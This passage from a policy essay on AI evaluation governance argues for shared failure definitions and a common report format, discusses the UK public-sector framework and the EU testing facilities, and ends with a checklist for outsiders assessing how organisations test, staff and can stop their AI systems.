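These objections are good reasons to keep test cases and limits local, but they don't justify each operator having its own definitions. Suppose one utility finds that its alarm assistant leaves out an important alarm in 6 of 200 cases, and another finds the same problem in 5 of 80. If both define "important" in the same way, they can pool their results and compare the two rates, whose difference could easily be due to chance. They can't do this if one counts only alarms that need action within ten minutes and the other counts every alarm.

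A common report format could include the AI system's exact version and settings, the operating envelope, the number of independent cases, the failures by type, the margin of error, and who did the testing. Each operator would choose its own cases and decide how many failures it can accept. TAIGR's voluntary working groups could write the format for utilities. It should be due for review at set intervals, perhaps every year, so that old methods don't stay in use by default.

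The UK public-sector framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* takes this middle course. It sets a minimum baseline for AI systems that affect the public, and lets departments adapt the tests to their own services and risks. Senior owners and governance boards decide whether a system goes ahead, and the framework provides for external assessors where appropriate. A department under pressure may adapt the baseline until its system passes, so it should publish its reason for any departure from the baseline.

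The European Union has shared physical facilities as well as methods. Its testing and experimentation facilities started in 2023, with a budget of more than €220 million over five years, and cover farming, healthcare, manufacturing and smart cities. Companies can test nearly finished AI products there in realistic conditions, much as drone companies do at shared test sites.

The European facilities show that organisations in many countries can share expensive equipment and specialists when public money covers much of the cost. They are weaker evidence that sharing works for systems already in use, because they mainly serve vendors preparing a product for sale. Better evidence would come from comparing the in-service failures of products tested at the facilities with those of similar products that were not.

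### A checklist for outsiders

A regulator, insurer or customer can learn more from recent examples than from written policies. In the checklist below, one question, on when to retire a system, is adapted from the CDAO's self-assessment list. Outsiders shouldn't combine the answers into a score, because good paperwork can't make up for having nobody who can stop a dangerous system.

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
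|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation know which AI it uses? | An inventory that includes last month's updates | A list copied from purchasing records |
| What must each system achieve? | A measure, limit, conditions and period, all written before the last test | "High accuracy" |
| Who tests it? | A named engineer who doesn't report to the system owner | Only the vendor's figures |
| Are there enough people? | A rota that covers nights and holidays whenever the system could do harm | One expert who is never away |
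| Can staff reproduce an old result? | They rerun a test from three months ago while the visitor watches | The vendor holds the only logs |
| Do they look for errors that nobody reported? | Random checks of outputs that seemed fine | Checks only after complaints |
| Have they tested the system with its users? | Results from ordinary staff with a normal workload | A demonstration by the vendor |
| How certain are the results? | The number of independent cases and a margin of error | A percentage on its own |
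| Can someone stop the system tonight? | The person on duty explains how, and gives the date of the last drill | That person would have to call a manager |
| Do bad results lead to action? | A past restriction, with the time from result to action | No failed test in three years |
| Does the organisation share what it learns? | One failure it reported, and one outside warning it followed up | A contract that forbids both |
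| When would it retire the system? | A written limit on errors or costs | Nobody has considered it |
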